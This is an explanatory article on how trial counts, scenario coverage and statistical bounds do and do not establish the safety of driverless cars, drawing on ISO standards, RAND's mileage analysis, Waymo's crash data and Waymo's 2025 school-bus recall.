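# Scenario coverage and trial counts in the safety testing of autonomous systems

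## What a test, a scenario and a hazard are

To test the safety of an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a robot or a software agent, testers put it into situations on the road, on a test site or in simulation and record whether it causes harm or comes close to doing so. Each execution of a test is a trial. Developers usually report how many miles were driven, simulated runs completed or tasks attempted, and how many failures occurred. How much can be concluded from these counts depends on what happened in the trials, which engineers describe with a fairly exact vocabulary. Most of that vocabulary comes from road vehicles, where it has begun to matter legally. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026),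 include a shared method for validating the vehicles.

A safety claim applies to the conditions that the developers designed the system for, called the operational design domain (ODD). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's brief on the draft regulation, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. If a car's ODD is city streets in daylight, driving badly on a mountain pass at night would not count against the claim. The ODD defines which conditions are included, but not how often each one occurs.

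### Scenes and scenarios

A scene is the state of the road, the weather and all the road users at one instant. A scenario is a sequence of scenes that describes how the situation develops. *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives an example that starts when a pedestrian steps into the street ahead of a car travelling at a preset speed. The car should slow down, stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

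The running example here comes from *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025). A driverless car has to join a main road from a side road with a yield sign. Another car is approaching on the main road and has priority. The driverless car can wait, or it can join ahead of the other car if there is room. In a test of this merge, the tester fixes where the driverless car starts and everything the other car will do. The driverless car responds with its own movements, and a checking procedure called the oracle returns a pass or a fail.

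Engineers write scenarios at four levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, such as "a car joins a main road at a yield sign while another car approaches." An abstract scenario states the same thing as formal constraints that a computer can process, for instance that both cars are heading for the merge point and the one on the main road has priority. A logical scenario adds numbers, some of which can be ranges. For example, the driverless car starts 40 metres from the merge point at 10 metres per second, and the other car starts anywhere from 20 to 200 metres away at 20 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every number, for example by starting the other car 120 metres away.

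Menzel and colleagues proposed the functional, logical and concrete levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the first definition of the abstract level to 2021. The divisions are a convenience, and ASAM's *Key terminology*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, treats the levels as points on a spectrum.

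One logical scenario can yield a very large number of concrete ones, as *SceML* (2021) points out. If the other car's starting distance varies in steps of one metre, the merge above yields 181 concrete scenarios. If each car's starting speed can also take 21 values, it yields 79,821. A simulator could run all of them, but they would cover only a dry road with a clear view.

The word "concrete" is also used somewhat loosely. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish a concrete scenario that fixes the starting conditions from one that records the complete course of events. The distinction matters when a developer changes the software, because the new version may behave differently from the same starting conditions. A pass on the old recording is then weak evidence about the new version.

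### Hazards and what sets them off

A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, pulling out onto a main road without leaving enough room for traffic is a hazard, but it can lead to a collision only if another car is approaching.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, is the main standard for the kind of hazard at issue here. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, as quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that this is circular, because the standard explains hazardous behaviour using terms that themselves depend on hazardous behaviour. The plainer sense of "hazard" is enough for judging a set of tests.

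ISO 21448 is useful mainly for distinguishing faults from other causes of dangerous behaviour. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a sensor that stops working or a program that departs from its designers' intention. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously without any such fault, because the specification left something out or the technology has a limit. A shortcoming of this kind can go unnoticed until some circumstance in a scenario, called the triggering condition, sets it off. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. On a curved road, the radar is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead in the lane. The system works as intended on straight roads, so testing only on those would not reveal the problem, however many miles the vehicle drove.

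The merge has several such weak points. Li and colleagues reduce it to two safe choices. The driverless car can wait, provided that its braking distance is no longer than its distance to the merge point. Or it can go first, provided that it needs no more time to reach the merge point than the other car does. (They also require enough room to brake behind any vehicle in front.) At least five separate causes can spoil this calculation and lead to a collision:

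| Cause | What goes wrong in the calculation | A circumstance that brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| The other car is hidden from view | The other car is missing from it | A hedge or a parked van at the corner |
| The other car's speed is misjudged | The other car's arrival time is too late | A car approaching unusually fast |
| The driverless car's acceleration is overestimated | Its own arrival time is too early | A wet road |
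| The priority rule is wrong | The car goes without checking for room | A junction layout that the rule does not fit |
| The brakes respond late | The braking distance is too short | A late decision to stop |

ISO distinguishes hazards caused by a fault from hazards that arise without one. Brakes that respond later than their specification allows have a fault, while a radar working at the limit of its accuracy does not. A wrong priority rule is a fault if the mistake is in the code, but not if it is in the specification.

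There is some direct evidence for the overestimate of acceleration. Li and colleagues ran eight openly available autopilots through merges and other junctions. Failures were most frequent when an autopilot switched from waiting to going, and at that point it often overestimated the car's ability to reach the merge point first. In the yield-sign merge, all eight failed at this transition in some test cases, from 0.8% for Apollo to 31.5% for LGSVL. The test cases explored the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps, so these are not failure rates to expect on the road.

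A car can also pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues work out that a car that holds its speed and ignores the other car will hit it only when both are within a short distance of the merge point at the same moment. If that distance is 5 metres and the other numbers come from the logical scenario above, the driverless car reaches the merge point after 4 seconds. It collides only if the other car started between 65 and 95 metres away, which covers 30 metres of the 180-metre range. If the tester spreads a thousand starting distances evenly over that range, the driverless car passes about 833 of the tests without responding to other traffic.

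Suppose a better car passes all thousand trials, with the same clear view and dry road throughout and the other car always travelling at 20 metres per second. The trials tested how well it judges gaps at that one speed. Nothing hid the other car, the tyres never slipped, and the junction always had the same layout. If the car stopped gently each time, the trials barely tested its brakes. The thousand passes may well be evidence about only one of the five causes.

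### How often the system fails

To get from trials to risk, one needs to know how often each scenario comes up in real use. This is the operational profile: the probability distribution of the scenarios that the system will meet. It adds to the ODD what the ODD lacks, a weight for every situation inside the boundary. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use it to define the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs, which is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile:

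pfs = Σ Op(x) × F(x), summed over every concrete scenario x in the ODD

Op(x) is how often scenario x occurs, as a share of all scenarios, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. The formula multiplies the two for each scenario and adds up the results. Zhao and colleagues write the sum as an integral because speeds and distances vary continuously. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other outcome the assessor chooses, as long as it means the same thing throughout. If the system can pass or fail the same scenario on different occasions, F(x) becomes the probability that it fails, between 0 and 1.

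Nobody can test every concrete scenario, so in practice the sum runs over groups of them, such as logical scenarios, with a failure rate for each group. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of merges have a clear view and a dry road, and the car fails in 1 of 10,000 of these. Another 4% have a clear view and a wet road, and the car fails in 1 of 1,000. In the remaining 1%, something hides the other car, and the car fails in 1 of 50. The pfs is then 0.000095 + 0.00004 + 0.0002 = 0.000335, or about 1 failure in 3,000 merges. About 60% of the failures come from the 1% of merges in which the other car is hidden.

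A defect's failure region is the set of concrete scenarios in which that defect makes the system fail. For the car that ignored all traffic, the stretch from 65 to 95 metres was a failure region. How much a failure region adds to the pfs depends on the operational profile. A defect that causes failures across a wide range of distances and speeds can still add little to the pfs if those distances and speeds almost never occur in traffic.

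### Testing to find defects and testing to estimate reliability

Developers test both to find defects so that somebody can fix them and to estimate how reliable the system already is, and these purposes are easily confused. Zhao and colleagues take the distinction from software engineering, where the two are called debug testing and acceptance testing. To estimate reliability, the tester draws scenarios from the operational profile. Ordinary driving does this automatically, which is why accumulated miles are suited to statistical analysis. To find defects, the tester can ignore the profile and choose scenarios where problems seem likely.

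A simple case from Zhao and colleagues shows how targeting difficult situations changes the chance of finding a defect. Suppose a car has one defect, whose failure region makes up a share q of the operational profile. The probability that t randomly drawn scenarios all miss it is (1 − q)^t. If the tester targets difficult situations instead, and each test has a chance d of hitting the defect, the probability that all t tests miss it is (1 − d)^t. If q is 1 in 10,000, d is 1 in 100 and t is 1,000, random testing misses the defect about 90% of the time, and targeted testing misses it about one time in 23,000.

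Aimed testing is therefore far better for this defect, but its results don't give a failure rate for the road. If ten of the thousand aimed tests fail, the 1% failure rate applies to a sample that somebody made difficult on purpose. In this case, it is a hundred times the true rate on the road.

Targeting tests at chosen scenarios is not always better than random sampling, either. If a tester divides 1,000 tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, the merge scenario gets 10. If merges make up a fifth of what the car meets in use, random sampling would have given them about 200 tests and been more likely to find a defect that appears only there. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general. They also cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so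 a test team can fix many of them and leave the system hardly any safer.

### Testing a part and testing the whole

Tests also differ in how much of the system they involve. A component test checks one part by itself. Engineers might compare a radar's speed estimates with known speeds, test the brakes on a rig, or give the planning software perfect information about the other car and see what it decides. A system test puts the complete vehicle, real or simulated, through the merge. ISO lists verification of sensing, of planning algorithms and of actuation (the parts that steer, drive and brake the car) separately from verification of the integrated system.

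Component tests can reproduce a particular cause with much less effort. A brake rig can produce ten thousand hard stops without a junction or another car. It cannot show whether a given delay matters in a merge, since that depends on how early the planner decides to stop and how far away the other car is at that point. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how a triggering condition produces a dangerously wrong output in one element, and how that output then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. The output alone does not determine the vehicle's behaviour, because the rest of the system may absorb the error or make it worse.

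*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures developers can use to judge a set of scenarios. Coverage is how much of the ODD the set addresses, diversity is how much the scenarios differ from one another, exposure is how likely each one is on the road, and criticality is how much risk it contains. None of these is defined as a count of causes. For example, the 79,821 merges on a dry road with a clear view would cover every listed combination of distance and speed but contain no hidden car.

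A report that a car has passed a thousand merges therefore leaves three questions open. The first is what that number proves, even if every trial was a fair draw from real traffic. The second, which hazard analysis addresses, is how the developer should have chosen the scenarios so that the tests could reveal all five causes. The third is what successful separate tests of the radar, the planner and the brakes add to a claim about the whole car, and what each part must guarantee to the others before the results can be combined.

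## What a count of failure-free trials can show

Suppose the driverless car completes a thousand merges without a failure, and the merges are a random sample of those it will meet in real use. This record can put an upper limit on the car's probability of failure per scenario (pfs), but the pfs could still be well above zero, because a car that fails rarely will usually get through a thousand trials.

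### The bound of 3/n

Let p be the chance that the car fails in any one trial. The car passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the car has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 merges. If p is 1 in 200, the chance is below 1%.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest value of p that the record leaves standing is the one that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

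Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For a thousand merges without a failure, the upper bound on pfs is 0.003, or 1 failure in 333 merges. Here, "95% confidence" means that any car with a higher pfs would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this car's pfs is below 0.003. Calculating that probability would require some idea of how good the car was before the trials began.

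The hypothetical car from the previous section, which fails in about 1 of 3,000 merges, has a 72% chance of getting through 1,000 random merges without a failure, even though it fails in 1 of every 50 merges where something hides the other car.

The 3 in the formula applies to 95% confidence and no failures. With no failures, it becomes 0.7 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. At 95% confidence, it becomes about 4.7 with one failure in the n trials and about 6.3 with two.

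### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driving by treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

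Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock give these examples, all at 95% confidence:

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
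| A rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million is a minimum. A car only as safe as a human driver would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by causing none. The chance of passing would be about 22% for a car with half the human fatality rate and about 74% for one with a tenth of the human rate.

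Showing a modest improvement takes billions of miles because chance easily hides a small difference. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a car that is 20% safer would have about 43. Because the second number varies randomly, the safer car would pass a test at 95% confidence only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing. A car that is only 5% safer would need to drive 215 billion.

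These calculations for an imperfect car use the normal distribution (the bell curve), which Kalra and Paddock say is suitable when the expected number of failures is above 30. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on it, because it is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, but it matters for a car much safer than a human driver. If the car's true fatality rate is 80% below the human one, then under the normal approximation 177 million miles would give it an 80% chance of passing. The exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, because the tester has to allow for up to two deaths.

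Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes their totals too low. The American fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a developer who spends a decade collecting miles may be comparing the car with an outdated rate.

### The older argument about software

Software engineers faced the same problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued that standard statistical methods require far more testing than is practical when lives depend on the program. For example, if a control program may fail no more than once in a billion hours, the 3/n bound requires 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take a thousand computers running at once over 300 years.

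Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as developers fix defects. They found that these models did not remove the need for so much testing. Zhao and colleagues add that such models can occasionally make seriously wrong predictions, even for a system on which they have usually been accurate, and are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

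Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites it on the limits of assessing software that needs ultra-high dependability, and notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty of demonstrating such levels through statistical testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest".

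Failure-free trials alone support only a modest prediction. Suppose that before testing, an assessor considers every value of p, the probability of failure per trial, between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. On this reasoning, a system that has run for a year without failing has roughly an even chance of getting through another year. To claim much more than that, the assessor needs knowledge from outside the trials.

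### Adding earlier evidence without overstating it

Developers usually know something about a system before they count failures. They may have analysed the design, tested the parts or run an earlier version for years. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the trial results. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it using the results. But no one can justify a complete prior for something as rare as a fatal crash, and a slightly optimistic prior can produce a very optimistic result.

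Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, a method that avoids relying on a single prior distribution. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before a car has driven any road miles, that its fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The claim under test is that the car is no worse than a human driver. The assessor has not specified how the 90% is spread over the low rates or where the other 10% lies, so the method assumes the least favourable case for both.

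The method puts all of the 90% probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate. Of the values the assessor's statement allows for that 90%, this one makes a clean record least likely, so the record supports it least. The method then puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car with a far higher rate would probably have killed someone already, so the clean miles would be strong evidence against such a rate. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is much harder to distinguish from a good one.

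Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the assessor's statement:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence (0.9), ε is the low rate (0.109 deaths per 100 million miles), b is the human rate (1.09) and n is the number of miles without a death. Setting the result to 95% and solving for n shows how much driving the earlier evidence replaces:

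| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With 90% prior confidence, the car needs about 200 million fewer miles than under Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With 50%, it needs slightly more than their 275 million. The two results aren't quite equivalent, because conservative Bayesian inference gives a probability that the claim is true and the classical bound does not. Still, the saving in the table comes entirely from the prior evidence. With 95% prior confidence, the assessor has already accepted the claim, so no miles are needed to support it.

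The difficulty therefore shifts to showing that design analysis and earlier tests justify 90% confidence in a rate of about one death per billion miles, which no test could have measured directly.

This simple version of the method also fails if a death occurs during the trials. The least favourable prior could then put the 90% at a rate of exactly zero, which a single death rules out, leaving only the 10% above the human rate. To get a useful answer after a death, the assessor must also justify a minimum rate that the car can't plausibly beat.

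### What real miles measure well

Counting failures works for harms that happen often enough, and it can reveal causes that a list of hazards leaves out. When trials come from ordinary operation, each cause contributes to the count in proportion to how often it does damage. If the invented car made 30,000 merges in real traffic, it would fail about ten times, and in about six of those cases something would have hidden the other car. The engineers would learn about hidden cars even if no one had included them in a test plan.

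Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the most informative public record of this kind. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts include crashes where another driver was at fault.

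Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with a little over 1,000 expected from its human benchmark, and about three serious ones, compared with 58 expected. Chance could have produced a count as low as three from a somewhat higher underlying rate, but even the upper end of an exact 95% interval, about nine crashes, is far below 58.

Any comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark, because nobody has records of humans driving the same trips. Waymo builds its benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting makes a large difference because the benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A national average would therefore be of little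 use as a comparison.

Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three quarters instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rate for serious crashes, for which it has no estimate of how many go unreported. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

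When Waymo announced the figures in September 2026, it wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It got 841 by subtracting the actual number of injury crashes from the number the benchmark predicted, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the same subtraction gives fewer than 600. The safety benefit would still be large, but the method is too uncertain to justify "at least".

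Independent researchers have reached a broadly similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, summarises its study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports that driverless car companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a person would normally have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes with the automation engaged, only 22% met that standard.

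Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure.

The study depended on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, but only a very large mistake would reverse the result, because at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. The study also relied on Waymo for the mileage, since companies must report crashes but not miles. IIHS therefore could not calculate a rate for any other company, and its president warned that the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

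Results varied by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco on its own page, but that figure is for injury crashes and covers a later period.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports one criticism of comparisons like these, that average human traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly reflect how well automatic emergency braking works. The breakdown by crash type makes that explanation doubtful. Emergency braking mainly stops a car from running into the one ahead, but the largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at intersections, at 96%, compared with 48% for crashes where one vehicle hit another from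 behind.

The other criticism, from Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, is that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases. This seems right as a warning about how people read the figures, because an 82% reduction is an average over everything the cars encountered, and they could still handle a rare situation badly without it being visible in that average.

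### Why deaths still cannot be compared

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles corresponds to about three deaths. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as average traffic, they would still have about a 5% chance of recording no deaths over that distance and about a 21% chance of recording no more than one. A low count would therefore be encouraging, but not conclusive evidence that the cars are safer than average traffic.

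Even the figure of three is rough. The national rate counts deaths across all types of vehicle and road, including motorcycles and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger vehicles on city streets. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it counts fatal crashes among those that caused "serious injury or worse" instead of reporting them separately.

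Combining the two keeps deaths in the count, but the total is then little evidence about deaths alone. Waymo had about three crashes in the combined category. If all three had been fatal, the reduction would still have been 95%, even though the number of deaths would have been close to that expected from the national rate. The percentage alone can't rule this out, though there is no reason to think it happened.

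Atlanta provides a smaller example of the same problem. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes over the company's first 5.4 million miles there, and that its cars had none. The page shows this kind of result as a 100% reduction. But a driver with the average crash rate would have had a 30% chance of the same record, and by the 3/n rule the record is compatible with a rate two and a half times the average.

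More driving will help sooner than Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars would suggest. Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, having added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, it could reach the necessary 580 million miles in about another year and a half if its true fatality rate is 80% below the national one. If the rate is only 20% lower, it would need 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years.

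Waymo had driven none of these miles when it first had to decide whether to put passengers in a car without a driver. Kalra and Paddock asked what test drives could establish before release, and their answer still holds for deaths. Waymo says it uses its crash record as a check after deployment and decides by other means whether software is safe enough to release.

### What has to stay the same

All of these calculations assume that the car has the same failure rate in every trial. Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption, though they think the standard models can still be a useful approximation.

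Updates are the more obvious problem. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. Waymo combines them because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that recent miles carry the most weight because there are more of them. The combined record is a reasonable measure of how the service has performed so far, but it is weaker evidence about next month's software. Suppose an update introduces a defect that causes a serious crash once in 10 million miles. There would be about a 90% chance of no such crash in the first million miles after release, and the long record from before the update would make the new version look safer than it is.

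The surroundings can also change while the car stays the same. If roadworks hid the other car in 10% of merges instead of 1%, the invented car's pfs would be about six times as high. Moving to a new city can have the same effect. The cities in Waymo's record get little or no snow, so its millions of miles provide no evidence about driving in snow.

Finally, the formula (1 − p)^n applies only if the trials are independent. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so one mistake can affect all of them, as Waymo's recall over its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses showed. Cars that repeat similar trips on the same streets also often meet similar situations. The correct value of n can therefore be far smaller than the number of miles or trials the developer reports.

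## Why repeating similar trials adds little evidence

The more strongly the results of similar trials are correlated, the fewer independent trials they are equivalent to. Even independent trials add little evidence if they leave out the circumstance that would make the car fail, or if the car could pass them while ignoring all other traffic.

### Trials that share their outcome

Suppose the driverless car attempts 10,000 merges, 100 at each of 100 junctions. All the merges at one junction share its layout, its hedges and its usual traffic, so a car that fails one of them is more likely to fail the others. The correlation between the results of merges at the same junction is written ρ. It is 0 if the result of one merge gives no information about another at that junction, and 1 if all the merges at a junction end the same way. Suppose also that merges at different junctions are independent.

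Score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single result. The average of all n results is the estimated failure rate. If the results were independent, the variance of that average would be σ²/n. When trials come in groups of m, each trial also shares a covariance of ρσ² with each of the other m − 1 trials in its group, so the variance of a group's total is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

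There are n/m groups. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

A smaller number of independent trials would have given the same variance. Statisticians call that number the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With n = 10,000, m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5. The 10,000 merges therefore measure the failure rate only as precisely as about 198 independent ones. Even a weak correlation has a large effect:

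| Correlation between merges at the same junction | Effective sample size of 10,000 merges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 |
| 0.1 | 917 |
| 0.5 | 198 |
| 1 | 100 |

More merges at the same junctions would add little evidence. If ρ is 0.5 and the car makes 10,000 merges at each junction instead of 100, the total rises to a million, but the effective sample size rises only from 198 to 200. Adding another 100 junctions, with 100 merges at each, would double the effective sample size from 198 to 396.

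For a record without failures, the cause of the correlation matters too. Suppose a defect makes the car fail half its merges at a few unusual junctions and none anywhere else, which gives a ρ of about 0.5. If the car then completes 100 merges at one junction without failing, that junction is almost certainly not one of the bad ones. But the car has visited only 100 junctions, so by the 3/n rule up to 3% of all junctions could be bad, and the car could be failing 1.5% of its merges. Treating the 10,000 merges as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, 50 times too low.

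Other kinds of correlation weaken the evidence less. If half the groups were exact replays of one merge and the other half each held 100 independent merges, ρ would average 0.5 and the formula would again give an effective sample size of 198. But the car would have passed 5,050 different merges, and the bound on its failure rate would be about 0.06%. The effective sample size is therefore only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence when there are no failures.

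An assessor cannot estimate ρ, the correlation between trial outcomes, from trials with no failures, because the outcomes do not vary. The assessor instead has to work out what the trials have in common that could make the car fail in all of them.

Simulated tests can contain a lot of hidden repetition. DoppelTest, a program that generates traffic in which the autopilot under test drives every vehicle, produced 330 scenarios, and 52 of them ended in accidents. Li and colleagues report that only 4 of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated the same situations with changes to objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Duplicates among the 278 scenarios without an accident would be harder to notice, because engineers have less reason to investigate a pass.

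### Circumstances too rare to meet by chance

Random trials easily miss a rare defect, as the earlier comparison with targeted testing showed, and they can miss a rare triggering condition in the same way. If an unusual obstruction at the corner occurs in 1 of every 100,000 scenarios, the probability that 10,000 random trials never include it is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

Even a trial that includes the condition may not reveal the problem. If the car fails in a fifth of the scenarios where the condition occurs, the 10,000 trials have only about a 2% chance of including a failure. The developer would need about 1.5 million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

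Now suppose the tester deliberately sets up the obstruction in fifty trials, each with the same 0.2 chance of failure. The probability that the car passes all fifty is 0.8^50, or about 0.00001. A million random trials would still have about a 14% chance of producing no failure.

The figure of 0.00001 applies only if the tester knows to test for this obstruction. If there is a 30% chance that nobody thought of it, the overall chance of missing the problem is also about 30%, and running 5,000 targeted trials instead of fifty would not reduce it. After the first few dozen trials of a known condition, the tester would usually do better to look for conditions missing from the list.

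The calculation also assumes that the fifty trials are independent. If they all use the same parked van, angle, software and approach speed, they may provide only as much evidence as a single trial. In the extreme case, the chance of missing the problem goes back up to 80%.

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but random routes through a simulated city can leave out whole types of road. Li and colleagues give the example of CARLA, an open driving simulator whose ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts. A developer could run a very large number of random routes on those maps and still have few tests of roundabouts.

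### Passes that required no response

The car that passed 833 of 1,000 merge tests while ignoring all other traffic passed by luck. Li and colleagues call a pass a false acceptance when it does not depend on the car having dealt with the difficulty in the test. The calculation behind this example works for any pair of speeds.

Call the stretch of road within a distance d on either side of the merge point the critical zone. A car that starts x metres from the merge point and holds a speed of v enters the zone after (x − d)/v seconds and leaves it after (x + d)/v seconds. If neither car changes speed, both are in the zone at the same moment only if

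|x₁/v₁ − x₂/v₂| ≤ d/v₁ + d/v₂

where 1 stands for the driverless car and 2 for the car on the main road. In the earlier example, one car was travelling twice as fast as the other. If the speeds are equal, they cancel out:

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ 2d

With a critical zone of 5 metres on each side, a car that never reacts collides only if the two starting distances differ by 10 metres or less. This is true whether both cars travel at 5 metres per second or at 25.

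With the same starting distances as before (40 metres for the driverless car, 20 to 200 for the other), collisions now occur only between 30 and 50 metres, so the car that never reacts passes about 89% of the tests. If the tester raises the upper limit to 400 metres, that car passes about 95%. The wider range covers more situations, but most of the added tests are ones any car would pass.

Li and colleagues therefore want each test to put the car in a situation where it will fail unless it changes speed. A tester could check this by first simulating every case with a car that holds its speed, and discarding the cases that car passes. With the range of 20 to 200 metres, that would leave about 1,100 of 10,000 cases.

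This filter would not catch a car that is too cautious. A car that stops at every junction, even an empty one, could pass all 1,100 remaining cases and still hold up traffic. The tester also has to check that the car goes when it safely can.

Li and colleagues extend their criticism to the incident rates that companies publish, which they think may be superficial. A car can follow another along a highway for a long distance using one simple policy, so they would judge it by how many conflicts it met and how each one ended. This is a good objection to using mileage as evidence that a car handles conflicts well, but a weaker objection to comparing crash rates with those of human drivers. Human mileage includes easy driving too, and if the roads and traffic are similar, the easy miles lower both rates.

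### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A new defect can appear in a system that has already driven a very large number of miles, as happened with Waymo's cars. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing.

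Waymo explained the defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long been programmed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

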